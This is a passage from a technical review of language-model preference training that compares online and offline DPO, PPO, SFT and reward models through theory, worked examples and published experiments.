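pairs, up to logarithmic factors. With $C(R)=10^6$, $R=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is roughly 7 million pairs against 10 billion, leaving constants aside.

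The first round does not have this benefit. In the example above, with a third as many pairs per round, the first bound would be 3.5, which is further out than the start, and the guarantee would fail. Both methods need about $C(R)$ pairs before they learn anything reliable, because the starting model writes the first batch in either case. Zhao and colleagues make the same point informally, arguing that online preference optimisation reshapes what the model already produces and does little to extend it. Kim and colleagues improve on purely on-policy data in this theory by designing a fixed distribution of informative prompts and answers and mixing it half and half with the policy's own samples. They prove that two rounds then suffice, however poor the initial coverage. Computing that distribution requires known features and a separate optimisation for every prompt, which is impractical for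 a large language model.

They also used one reward model to label the pairs in both arms of each comparison, a control that Guo and colleagues' experiments lacked. On TL;DR, online DPO with a 1.4-billion-parameter model improved over five rounds. Offline DPO, trained for five passes over the starting model's own samples, levelled off early and got worse after the first pass. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate rose from 32.0% to 41.3% with off-policy DPO and to 45.4% with three rounds of on-policy DPO, so off-policy training achieved about 70% of the total gain. The on-policy runs also used new answers in each round, so fresher samples came with a larger number of different answers.

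*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares online and offline DPO when both get the same number of calls to a scoring program. The models predict protein structures, and the score measures similarity to the correct structure on a scale from 0 to 1. With 100 calls, the two versions were about equal. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many calls it had. The widening gap is consistent with early rounds making later samples more useful, though the comparison covers only one protein.

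Language-model training breaks several assumptions behind Kim and colleagues' bounds. The bounds require fixed features and a model that can represent the ideal policy, but a neural network learns its features during training and may be unable to represent that policy. The proof also requires each round to find the exact minimum of the DPO loss, whereas a real run takes a limited number of gradient steps. Song and colleagues' guarantee for online training similarly requires the algorithm to fully optimise its objective, which PPO only approximates. It also requires the preference pairs to come from the reference model, but many public datasets contain other models' answers. Both analyses rely on Bradley-Terry preferences, which rule out cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

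The most consequential assumption in Kim and colleagues' proof is that the labeller's choices follow the true preferences however far the policy has moved. With any other labeller, the policy converges to that labeller's preferences instead. Tang and colleagues found that a learned judge became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the pairs the judge was trained on. Past a certain KL divergence, the online policy's win rate fell as well.

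## The case that penalising worse answers also matters

The SFT loss only raises the probability of good answers, whereas PPO and DPO also lower the probability of particular bad ones. If this penalty matters, part of PPO's advantage over SFT comes from its loss, and offline DPO should beat SFT on the same dataset without any fresh samples. Tajwar and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction and found that it held on most of their tasks. Combining a penalty with fresh samples generally did better than using either alone.

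### One training step on three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, which the model gives with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and B is the best. The model keeps a score for each answer, called a logit, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. The gradient that makes B more probable is

$$\frac{\partial \log\pi(\mathrm B)}{\partial z_i}=\mathbf 1[i=\mathrm B]-\pi(i),$$

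where $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$ and the first term is 1 for B and 0 otherwise. One SFT step of size 1 on B therefore changes the logits of A, B and C by −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1. A contrastive step also subtracts the same kind of gradient for the rejected answer. The changes become −1, +1 and 0 when A is the rejected answer, and 0, +1 and −1 when C is.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
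| SFT on B | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Contrastive step, B chosen and A rejected | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| Contrastive step, B chosen and C rejected | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

Penalising A, the model's usual answer, works well, but penalising C is worse than having no penalty. SFT on B lowers A's logit by 0.6, and the penalty on C raises it by the same amount, because probability taken from a rejected answer goes mostly to whatever is already likely. On its own, the penalty on C would raise A from 0.60 to 0.71 and lower B from 0.30 to 0.26. The benefit of a penalty therefore depends on whether the model actually gives the rejected answer.

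The table makes the penalty on A look somewhat more useful than it is, because the contrastive step is longer. An SFT step of equal length would take B to 0.73, slightly above the contrastive step's 0.72. The SFT gradient is by definition the direction in which B's probability rises fastest, so if the best answer is known, adding a penalty can't improve on a short SFT step of the same length.

But preference data rarely identify the best answer, because a chosen answer is only better than the one it was paired with. Suppose the model writes both answers in every pair, and the judges rank B above A and A above C. Among pairs of two different answers, B wins 78% and A wins the other 22%, all against C. A model trained with SFT on the chosen answers will settle at producing B 78% of the time and A 22%, however long it trains. A contrastive loss on the same pairs keeps lowering A's probability,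 because A loses three times as often as it wins.

### Tasks with likely and unlikely good answers

Tajwar and colleagues built tasks that differ in how probable the good answers are under the reference model. The simplest is a bandit problem, in which a learner makes one choice and receives one reward. The prompt is a single token from a vocabulary of 100, the answer is ten tokens long, and the reward is the average of a score for each token. With the tokens numbered from 0 to 99, the two versions of the score are

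$$R_1(a)=\exp\!\Big(-\Big(\tfrac{a-70}{10}\Big)^2\Big),\qquad R_2(a)=\exp\!\Big(-\Big(\tfrac{a-20}{10}\Big)^2\Big).$$

The reference model favours tokens around number 15, close to the peak of $R_2$. A token at the peak of $R_1$ is only about an eighth as likely as one at the peak of $R_2$. If the ten tokens are independent, the best answer under $R_1$ is roughly a billion times less likely than the best answer under $R_2$.

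Three more tasks train a language model to write answers of a certain length, so the experimenters can measure the true reward exactly. Min Length rewards short answers, and the ideal length is zero. Mode Length rewards answers with a length close to 203, the average in the dataset, so the reference model is already near the goal. Skew Length has the same goal as Min Length, but its preference data cut 95% of the answers to short random lengths and leave 5% as the SFT model wrote them, so the data contain many good answers that the reference model would seldom write. In all three tasks, the algorithms use only preference pairs or a reward model trained on them.

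Two larger experiments used ordinary preference data. For AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human feedback, Pythia-1.4B generated two answers to each prompt and a separate "gold" reward model labelled which was better. For UltraFeedback, a dataset about ten times larger, the answers came from many models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The policy in the UltraFeedback experiment was Mistral-7B, which had already undergone SFT on conversations generated by GPT-3.5.

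### Fresher samples and reused samples

Tajwar and colleagues varied how fresh the samples were by changing how many answers the model wrote before training on them. Each update used 64 answers. When the model wrote 64 at a time, every update used the current model's answers, but when it wrote 256, the last of the four updates used answers from a model three updates old.

Fresher samples gave faster learning and higher rewards on both bandit problems, though the difference was much smaller under $R_2$. In Min Length, PPO improved faster with batches of 64 or 128 answers than with 192 or 256, and the gaps were larger in Skew Length. Freshness made almost no difference in Mode Length, apart from some instability in the freshest runs. On AlpacaFarm, fresher samples raised the gold reward for both REINFORCE and reward-weighted regression (RWR), which fine-tunes on every sample with a weight that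 grows exponentially with its reward. RWR has a positive-only loss, as does Tang and colleagues' best-of-2 training, so fresh samples can help even without a penalty on worse answers.

A second set of runs took several passes over each batch before drawing another. This also makes the samples stale, but it trains more on each one. In Min Length, PPO did about as well with eight passes as with one. Best-of-$N$ training did better with two passes than with one and got worse with many. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's clipping, which limits the influence of stale samples. Best-of-$N$ training has no such limit, so repeated passes pull the policy back towards an earlier version. On the bandit, RWR showed no steady trend. It learned faster with five passes than with two, and faster with ten than with seven.

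### A penalty without fresh samples

The second comparison uses only offline data. On the bandit, Tajwar and colleagues compared IPO with two positive-only methods, RWR and best-of-$N$ training. IPO reached a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence under $R_1$. They then added a term to best-of-$N$ training that lowers the probability of the answers it would otherwise discard. This closed most of the gap to IPO, which is good evidence that the penalty matters because so little else changed. RWR's poor result also supports this. RWR uses the rewards of bad answers, but only to give those answers small positive weights, so information about which answers were bad was not enough by itself.

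The added term was unstable because a loss that only pushes an answer's probability down has no minimum, so the term had to be switched off for any answer whose probability had already fallen below a threshold.

Offline DPO also beat SFT on the chosen answers in Min Length, Skew Length, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback. The AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback results matter most because their prompts and preferences are far closer to ordinary use than a task that rewards the shortest answer. Since SFT discards the rejected answers, the experiment measures the combined value of seeing them and pushing them down. The distinction hardly matters to someone deciding how to use an existing dataset, because a positive-only loss has little use for rejected answers.

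### Both ingredients together

Online DPO and online IPO combine fresh samples with a contrastive loss. The table compares them with PPO and with methods that use only one of the two.

| Method | Fresh samples | Penalty | Bandit with $R_1$, reward | Min Length, final length | Skew Length, final length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO or IPO | no | yes | 0.82 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| Online RWR | yes | no | 0.88 | 65.5 | 15.8 |
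| PPO | yes | yes | 0.92 | 20.5 | 15.8 |
| Online DPO or IPO | yes | yes | 0.92 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

On the bandit and in Skew Length, the online contrastive loss beats both the method with only on-policy sampling and the method with only a contrastive loss. In Min Length it only matches offline DPO, but trains in 0.4 hours rather than 1.3. Min Length also gives the clearest sign that the loss matters separately from the sampling, since offline DPO ends at a length of 1 and online RWR at 65.5. Some of that difference may come from the reward model, which RWR uses and offline DPO doesn't.

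Several of these averages are noisy. The error on PPO's Min Length result is 25.4, larger than the result itself, and the error on offline DPO's 11.8 is 14.0. PPO's results are still hard to explain simply, because it has fresh samples and a penalty yet trails online DPO on both length tasks. Tajwar and colleagues suggest that a contrastive loss extracts a stronger and less noisy signal from the same samples, but they don't claim that online DPO always beats PPO. Xu and colleagues found the reverse on dialogue and programming. The evidence for combining fresh samples with a penalty comes from the bandit and the length tasks, and later comparisons cover many more losses.

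In Mode Length, all the methods, offline or online, with or without a penalty, end up about the same distance from the target of 203. The reference model already writes answers of roughly that length, so little probability has to move, and offline supervised training is enough. In the bandit, the gap between IPO and the best positive-only method is smaller under $R_2$, though it doesn't close. In a simplified version with one-token answers, best-of-$N$ training beat IPO under $R_2$. The advantage of the penalty, like that of fresh samples, is largest when good answers are unlikely under the reference model.

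### Mode-seeking and mode-covering losses

Tajwar and colleagues explain both ingredients by the fact that the KL divergence between two distributions depends on which one supplies the samples. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. The forward divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)$ averages over the answers of $\pi^*$ and grows large if the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives any of them too little probability. Minimising it is mode-covering, since the policy has to spread its probability over every kind of good answer. The reverse divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*)$ averages over the policy's own answers. Minimising it is mode-seeking, since the policy can keep it fairly low by concentrating on one kind of good answer.

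Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence. Writing the reward in terms of $\pi^*$, as the derivation of DPO does, turns the usual objective into

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\|\pi^*\big),$$

and $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on the policy. Offline supervised methods minimise a forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\tilde\pi\|\pi_\theta)$, where $\tilde\pi$ is the distribution of the training answers after any weighting. This target is generally different from $\pi^*$. In the three-answer example, SFT on the chosen answers has a target of 78% B and 22% A, whatever the best policy may be. Part of what looks like a difference between covering and seeking is therefore a difference in what the two losses aim at.

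For a model with a separate logit for each answer, Tajwar and colleagues work out how one step of size $\eta$ changes the probabilities. With current distribution $p$ and target $q$, and up to a constant that is the same for all answers, the changes in $\log p(y)$ are

$$\text{forward: }\ \eta\,\big(q(y)-p(y)\big),\qquad \text{reverse: }\ \eta\,p(y)\Big[\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}+\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)\Big].$$

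In the earlier example, the model gave answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose B and C are now equally good, and the target is 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. One forward step of size 1 gives 0.43, 0.41 and 0.17. It raises C by a larger factor than B because C is further below its target. One reverse step gives 0.37, 0.49 and 0.14. It lowers the bad answer A more than the forward step does, and it raises B, the likelier of the good answers, by a larger factor than C. Both methods reach the target with enough steps, but training usually stops early, when the reverse step has removed more bad behaviour.

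This result covers a single step on unrelated answers, and it holds only under conditions on $p$ and $q$. The factor $p(y)$ also makes the reverse step small for rare answers. Suppose a model gives a good answer with probability 0.001 and the target is 0.9. The forward step raises that answer's logit by about 0.9 and the reverse step by about 0.009. Yet in the experiments, on-policy training had its largest advantage when good answers were rare, which mode-seeking alone can't explain. A likelier explanation is that real answers are related, so a model rewarded for slightly shorter answers soon writes some that are shorter still, and can approach a distant goal in stages.

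The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the same two divergences and connects them to forgetting. Minimising the forward divergence to cover a new target takes probability away from what the model could already do, whereas minimising the reverse divergence can shift the nearest behaviour and leave the rest unchanged.

### What the theory proves about penalties

Offline DPO doesn't minimise the reverse divergence, so Tajwar and colleagues need a separate argument for it. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, $c$ the weight on the penalty for the rejected answer, and $\eta$ the step size. To first order, adding the penalty to a step changes the log-probability of the chosen answer by $-\eta c\,g_l^\top g_w$ and changes the gap between the two log-probabilities by $\eta c\,(\|g_l\|^2-g_l^\top g_w)$.

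They prove that for any model there is some choice of pairs for which training with the penalty widens the gap at least as fast as training without it. If the inner product of the two gradients, $g_l^\top g_w$, is also zero or negative on average throughout training, the chosen answers end up at least as probable as they would without the penalty. Neither result covers the particular pairs in a real dataset, and a wider gap doesn't guarantee better answers.

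In the three-answer example, $g_l^\top g_w$ is −0.44 when A is the rejected answer, so the condition holds and the penalty helps B. When C is the rejected answer, it is +0.06, so the condition fails and B ends at 0.56, compared with 0.59 under SFT alone. The penalty nevertheless adds more to the gap with C (1.20) than with A (0.70), so choosing the rejected answer by the gap alone would favour C, the worse choice.

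The proof uses the fact that the gradient of the log-probability averages to zero over the model's own answers. The chosen answer's gradient is aligned with itself, so its alignment with the gradients of the model's other answers must be negative on average. A rejected answer sampled from the model therefore tends to satisfy the condition, while one from elsewhere may not. This guarantee is weak for long answers. Any particular long answer has a tiny probability, so the average over the others is barely below zero, and the similarity between the chosen and rejected answers matters far more.

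### Why the chosen answer often becomes less probable too

The main objection to the penalty is that DPO often makes the chosen answer less probable along with the rejected one. Tang and colleagues saw this in their runs, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test data as well as training data. If training makes both answers less probable, it is hard to credit the penalty with steering the model towards good answers.

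In Tajwar and colleagues' experiments on AlpacaFarm with Pythia-1.4B, DPO lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected answers. On UltraFeedback with Mistral-7B, it raised the probability of chosen answers and lowered that of rejected ones. SFT on the chosen answers raised both probabilities in both experiments, so it too failed to separate the two kinds properly. The researchers suggest that DPO's results differed because Mistral has greater capacity and because the paired answers in UltraFeedback differ more, as a GPT-4 answer may be paired with one from GPT-3.5. On the bandit problem, contrastive training raised the probability of chosen answers when there were few prompts and lowered it when there were many. But DPO still earned a higher gold reward than SFT on AlpacaFarm, so a fall in the probability of chosen answers doesn't necessarily make the model worse.

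*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives one harmless reason why a preferred answer can become less likely during DPO training. In its analysis, a DPO step makes an answer more likely when the answer's true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance implied by the current model, which is one half for every answer at the start of training. An answer that won one comparison but would lose most others should therefore become less likely.

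Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show that the fall in the chosen answer's probability can also be harmful, and that it can happen even when a model is trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to variants such as lower-case "yes". They call the fall likelihood displacement, and describe it as benign if the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are not.

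None of this can happen in the three-answer example, where each answer has its own logit and B always gains. In a language model the logits share parameters. The network summarises the text so far as a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and compares it with a stored list for each token. A contrastive step moves the hidden embedding along the difference between the lists for the chosen and the rejected token. Most of what "No" and "Never" share, including their negative meaning, cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining direction can point towards "Yes".

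For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of the same effect. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected answer. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2.$$

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. In training runs on 512-pair subsets of UltraFeedback, grouped by this score, the probability of the chosen answers fell more when the score was higher, and it rose on the lowest-scoring pairs. The edit distance between the two answers did not predict the fall.

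In their most troubling experiment, they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers to each request, and a judge preferred refusals to compliance. The model was already fairly cautious, so in over 70% of pairs both answers were refusals, and DPO had to lower the probability of one refusal in favour of another. The refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

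The models had generated both answers in those pairs themselves. This limits the lesson of the three-answer example, because penalising a common answer can still backfire if it closely resembles the chosen one. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop but raised refusals less than this filtering did. A human-labelled dataset with answers from many other models caused no displacement, perhaps because its pairs contrasted more clearly. DPO has still improved many chat models, and Razin and colleagues take this as a sign that displacement is often benign in general instruction following.

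### Penalising answers the model no longer gives

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) study what happens when training penalises an answer. They prove for a simple softmax model that making one answer less likely always raises the probability of whichever other answer was most likely beforehand. The less likely the rejected answer was, the more that top answer gains and the more all the others tend to lose. They call this the squeezing effect. In offline DPO on other models' answers, both the chosen and the rejected answer may be improbable, so a strong penalty can lower the probability of nearly every answer, including the chosen one. None of the answers they tracked during DPO became more probable. The probability goes to the answer that was already most likely, which may be just a repeated phrase. Samples from the current model are seldom so improbable,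 which would help to explain why DPO works better with them.

Squeezing is much the same effect that Tajwar and colleagues call mode-seeking and count as an advantage of the penalty. In both accounts, probability taken from rejected answers goes mainly to the answers that were already most likely. Whether this helps depends on how good those answers are. In the three-answer example, the most likely answer is A, so the penalty helps only if it falls on A itself.

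*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that repetition makes matters worse. Updates towards a good answer weaken as it becomes likely, but updates away from a bad answer don't weaken as it becomes rare. This hardly matters with fresh samples, because the model is no longer penalised for an answer once it stops giving it. With a fixed dataset, the model is penalised for the same answer on every pass.

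Their analysis also shows what a moderate penalty achieves. Let $m_+$ be the average answer in the positive feedback, $m_-$ the average in the negative feedback, and $\rho$ the total weight of the negative feedback relative to the positive. If $\rho$ is below 1, training settles at

$$m^\star=m_+ +\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,(m_+-m_-),$$

provided that this is a possible policy. Suppose there are two answers, and the better one has 60% of the positive weight and 20% of the negative weight. Positive-only training stops at 60%. With $\rho=\tfrac13$, training settles at 80%. At $\rho=\tfrac12$ the formula gives 100%, and the policy drifts towards that limit without ever settling. DPO weights the two answers of a pair equally, which corresponds to $\rho=1$, although it also shrinks the weight of a pair as the gap grows. In Huo and colleagues' experiments, an intermediate penalty could improve the reward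 on held-out cases. They recommend leaving the penalty alone for answers the model still gives and fading it out exponentially for answers that have become very improbable.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) takes the same approach within DPO and attributes the damage to penalties on already improbable answers, not to penalties in general. *GAW-PO* (2026) applies the alignment condition of Tajwar and colleagues to individual tokens. It protects a token in the rejected answer if the token's gradient aligns with the gradient of the chosen answer or with the average gradient over all chosen answers.

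Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, found that removing DPO's penalty on rejected answers early in training lowered the win rate, even though the penalty seemed counterproductive at that stage. They split each update into the part that raises chosen answers and the part that lowers rejected ones, then measured at each checkpoint whether either part made the finished model's answers more likely. On prompts like those in training, most of the increase came from the part that raises chosen answers. On prompts from another dataset, that part at first made the finished model's answers more likely while the penalty made them less likely, and later the reverse was true.

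In PPO and GRPO, by contrast, the penalty opposed the positive updates throughout, which Wang and colleagues interpret as keeping the model exploring. Their measurements are consistent with this but don't establish it, because a model can move away from the final answers without finding better ones. When the samples are perfectly fresh, there may also be a simpler explanation: the negative weights only reduce noise, as they do in REINFORCE with a baseline. Tajwar and colleagues likewise conjecture that a penalty helps by making the learning signal less noisy, but leave proving this to future work.

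## The case that the reward model explains the gains

PPO also relies on a separate reward model, and on a third view this model produces the gain. Training first fits the reward model to score answers, then searches for answers that it scores highly. On this view, fresh samples and penalties on worse answers matter only because they help carry out that search. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) defend this view in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, starting from a puzzle about information.

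### A puzzle about information

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) here means fitting a reward model to preference pairs and then optimising the policy against it. Since DPO can train on the same pairs directly, RLHF looks like a pointless detour. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no calculation on a dataset can add information about whatever generated it:

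$$I(H;\hat r)\le I(H;\mathcal D).$$

Here $H$ stands for people's true preferences, $\mathcal D$ for the preference pairs, $\hat r$ for the reward model fitted to those pairs, and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The policy's own samples can't add information about $H$ either, because their labels come from the reward model, not from people. Sampling isn't strictly necessary, since a computer could in principle use the reward model to find the best policy by working backwards through every possible answer.

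The gain from online training is puzzling only when the judge was trained on the same preference pairs that offline training uses. If a larger model labels the samples, as in Guo and colleagues' main experiments, or a program tests them, each label adds new information, so a gain is unsurprising. But in Tang and colleagues' experiments, the judge was trained on the same pairs as the offline run, and online training still did better.

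### When RLHF and offline training agree

Swamy and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward model. A global reward model outputs one score for a whole answer. A local reward model is a policy used as a judge, and its score is the sum of the log-probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens, $\log\pi(y\mid x)$.

In their first theorem, they prove that RLHF produces the same policy as offline maximum likelihood, which picks the policy that makes the observed preferences most probable. They assume that global and local reward models can express the same functions, and that training always finds the exact, unique optimum. They also replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are.

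The proof has two steps. Both kinds of reward model minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss over the same functions, so they end at the same function, and $\hat r(x,y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that offline training finds. The reinforcement learning stage then maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]+\mathrm{entropy}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

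This is largest when $\pi=\hat\pi$, so reinforcement learning ends at the policy that offline training had already found.

A second theorem restores the reference model and shows that RLHF is equivalent to DPO. It also assumes that the model can represent the policies that minimise the two offline losses over all possible policies. The reward model then equals $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and substituting this into the RLHF objective gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})$.

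For example, suppose that answer A beats answer B in 75% of comparisons, that the reference model gives A 20% and B 80%, and that $\beta=1$. A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives A a reward $\ln 3\approx1.10$ higher than B's. RLHF therefore triples A's odds from 1:4 to 3:4, which makes A's probability 3/7, or 43%. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when the policy has raised A's odds by the same factor, so DPO also gives A 43%.

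The last equivalence concerns SPIN, or self-play fine-tuning, which treats a human-written answer as the chosen one and the model's own sample as the rejected one. With a linear loss in place of DPO's logistic one, SPIN's average update is the SFT update minus a term proportional to

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

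Linear SPIN is therefore SFT with extra noise, whatever the models can represent. Penalising the model's own samples without judging their quality has no effect on average. This result doesn't carry over directly to the logistic loss, which weights some pairs more than others.

### The summarisation experiments

These theorems predict no gain from online training, so Swamy and colleagues tested whether online training still helps when the experiment matches the theorems' assumptions as closely as possible. They trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, with about 93,000 preference pairs. The reward model and the offline DPO policy started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same pairs. The reward model differed only in having an extra layer that outputs a score.

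For the online runs, the policy wrote 25 answers to each prompt and the reward model ranked them. The top answer became the chosen one and the bottom answer the rejected one. The online and offline runs both used the DPO loss with the same hyperparameters and number of updates, and GPT-4o judged the finished policies. Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO across three seeds. In a comparison that varied the amount of preference data, its win rate was 10 to 12 points higher at every amount.

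Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, using no new human judgements, and improved it more than a second pass over the offline pairs did. The advantage held on the training objective, which combines the likelihood of the preference data with the KL penalty, so online DPO was not simply exploiting GPT-4o's biases.

These runs are only loosely "online", because the policy generated all its answers in one batch before training, and the samples went out of date just as offline data do. The comparison also varies more than whether a reward model is used. The online pairs come from the starting policy, whereas the human-labelled pairs come from many policies. Choosing the best and worst of 25 answers gives a clearer contrast than most human pairs, and the online loss rescaled the model's logits to match the low sampling temperature. Any of these differences could contribute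 to the 10 to 12 points.

### Explanations that Swamy and colleagues reject

They consider five existing explanations of the gap and find each incomplete. Their only argument against the idea that on-policy samples are valuable in themselves is the information argument. Tang and colleagues had reached that idea by eliminating alternatives.

Song and colleagues attribute the gap to offline DPO's failure to keep the policy near the reference model. Swamy and colleagues reply that adding the missing KL penalty, as HyPO does, closes only part of the gap. They add that SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, does well on several benchmarks, and that both arms of their own experiment used the same regulariser. This last point is weaker than it looks, because how well the DPO loss keeps a policy near the reference model depends on which answers it trains on.

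Online samples may help by making the optimisation easier. Redundant information can reduce the computation needed to find a solution, as extra digits do in a sudoku that already has only one solution. To test this, Swamy and colleagues added prompts from the SFT dataset, which nearly tripled the online training data but barely changed the win rate.

The gain from online DPO doesn't depend on varied data, which reward models might use better than policies do. In a test on a narrow dataset, where the SFT policy wrote every answer and GPT-4o picked the winners, one round of online DPO on top of the offline DPO policy still raised the win rate.

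But when online DPO started from the SFT policy in the same experiment, it only matched offline DPO, which is awkward for their view. Both arms now trained on the SFT policy's answers, and using a reward model brought no benefit. The gain returned only when a newer policy wrote new answers. The sampling explanation fits this pattern at least as well as the reward-model explanation. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, suggest instead that the 1.4-billion-parameter policy was too limited for online DPO to improve it much.

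The last candidate explanation is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers, as Tajwar and colleagues assume. Swamy and colleagues compared a global reward model, a local one and DPO's implicit one, which is local but measured relative to the reference model. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, the global model was the most accurate and DPO's the least. They then used each model to pick the best of $N$ answers written by the SFT or DPO policy, and the quality of the picks followed the same ranking as $N$ grew. The models that did better on familiar answers therefore also did better on new ones, but this does not explain why models with the same backbone and data differ.

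### Judging may be simpler than writing

One proposed explanation is a generation-verification gap, in which checking an answer is easier than producing one. Suppose a prompt asks for the two prime factors of 8,633. To check the answer "89 and 97", a judge only has to multiply the two numbers. A policy that writes the smaller factor first must make "8" likely as the first digit, so it needs to find the factors before it starts writing.

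The same problem appears in the mathematics of token-by-token writing. Under the entropy-regularised objective, the best policy's score for each next token is, up to a constant,

$$Q(x,y_{\le t})=\log\sum_{y'\ \text{starting with}\ y_{\le t}}\exp\big(r(x,y')\big).$$

A global reward model has to learn only $r$, the score of a finished answer, but a policy has to encode $Q$, which depends on a sum over every way of finishing the answer from each point. DPO fits a policy directly, so it has to learn this harder function from the preference pairs. Computing a policy's implied reward takes only a logarithm, while deriving a policy from a reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

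This doesn't yet explain why a simpler function should need less data, since the theorem's two classes contain equally many candidates. Swamy and colleagues add the premise that neural network training tends to find simple functions, and needs fewer examples to find them than complex ones. If so, fitting a reward model selects a simple reward, and the second stage considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas offline training searches among all policies.

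RLHF restricted to simple rewards is provably equivalent to maximum likelihood restricted to the matching policies. The proof requires that the policy class contain the exact optimum for the learned reward, and that the best-fitting restricted policy have an implied reward that is also simple. If another policy in the restricted set fitted the preference pairs better than the RLHF policy, its implied reward would be a simple reward that fits better than the learned one. This is impossible because the learned reward was chosen as the best-fitting simple reward. The theorem assumes that training prefers simple rewards, which has to be tested empirically.

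### Attempts to make the gain disappear

The hypothesis predicts that online training loses its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Before testing this, Swamy and colleagues looked for evidence that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of $N$ summaries nearly as well as models of the policy's size, and much larger ones did no better. This suggests that a small network is enough to judge a summary.

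The next experiment made the writing task easier by using two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53. Summaries this short require almost no planning ahead. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. On 6,000 prompts, a round of online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about 1 percentage point.

Next they made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. Judging exactly by this metric requires the reference summary for every prompt, and a policy that had learned those summaries could write them out. Online DPO did no better than offline DPO. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

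Both results fit the prediction, but other explanations predict them too. A dataset covers two-word answers far better than full summaries, so Song and colleagues' coverage theory also implies a smaller online gain for two-word answers. In the ROUGE-L test, the learned reward model has no access to the reference summary and may judge new answers poorly. Guo and colleagues had already found that online DPO loses most of its advantage when the judge is weak.

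The hypothesis also predicts that the online advantage should vanish with unlimited preference data, because enough pairs would determine the right policy without a reward model. The advantage did not shrink across the dataset sizes that Swamy and colleagues tried. They suggest that summarisation needs far more pairs than are available. If so, this experiment could hardly have counted against the hypothesis. A more useful prediction is that the online advantage should grow on tasks that need longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations and work by software agents.

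### Explicit and implicit reward models

If the reward model explains the gain, an explicit reward model, trained separately, should judge responses more accurately than the implicit one inside a DPO policy, whose score is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using Gemma and Mistral models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. The two were about equal on data like the training data, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of comparisons. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead over 90% of the time, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 points on average and by at most 7.

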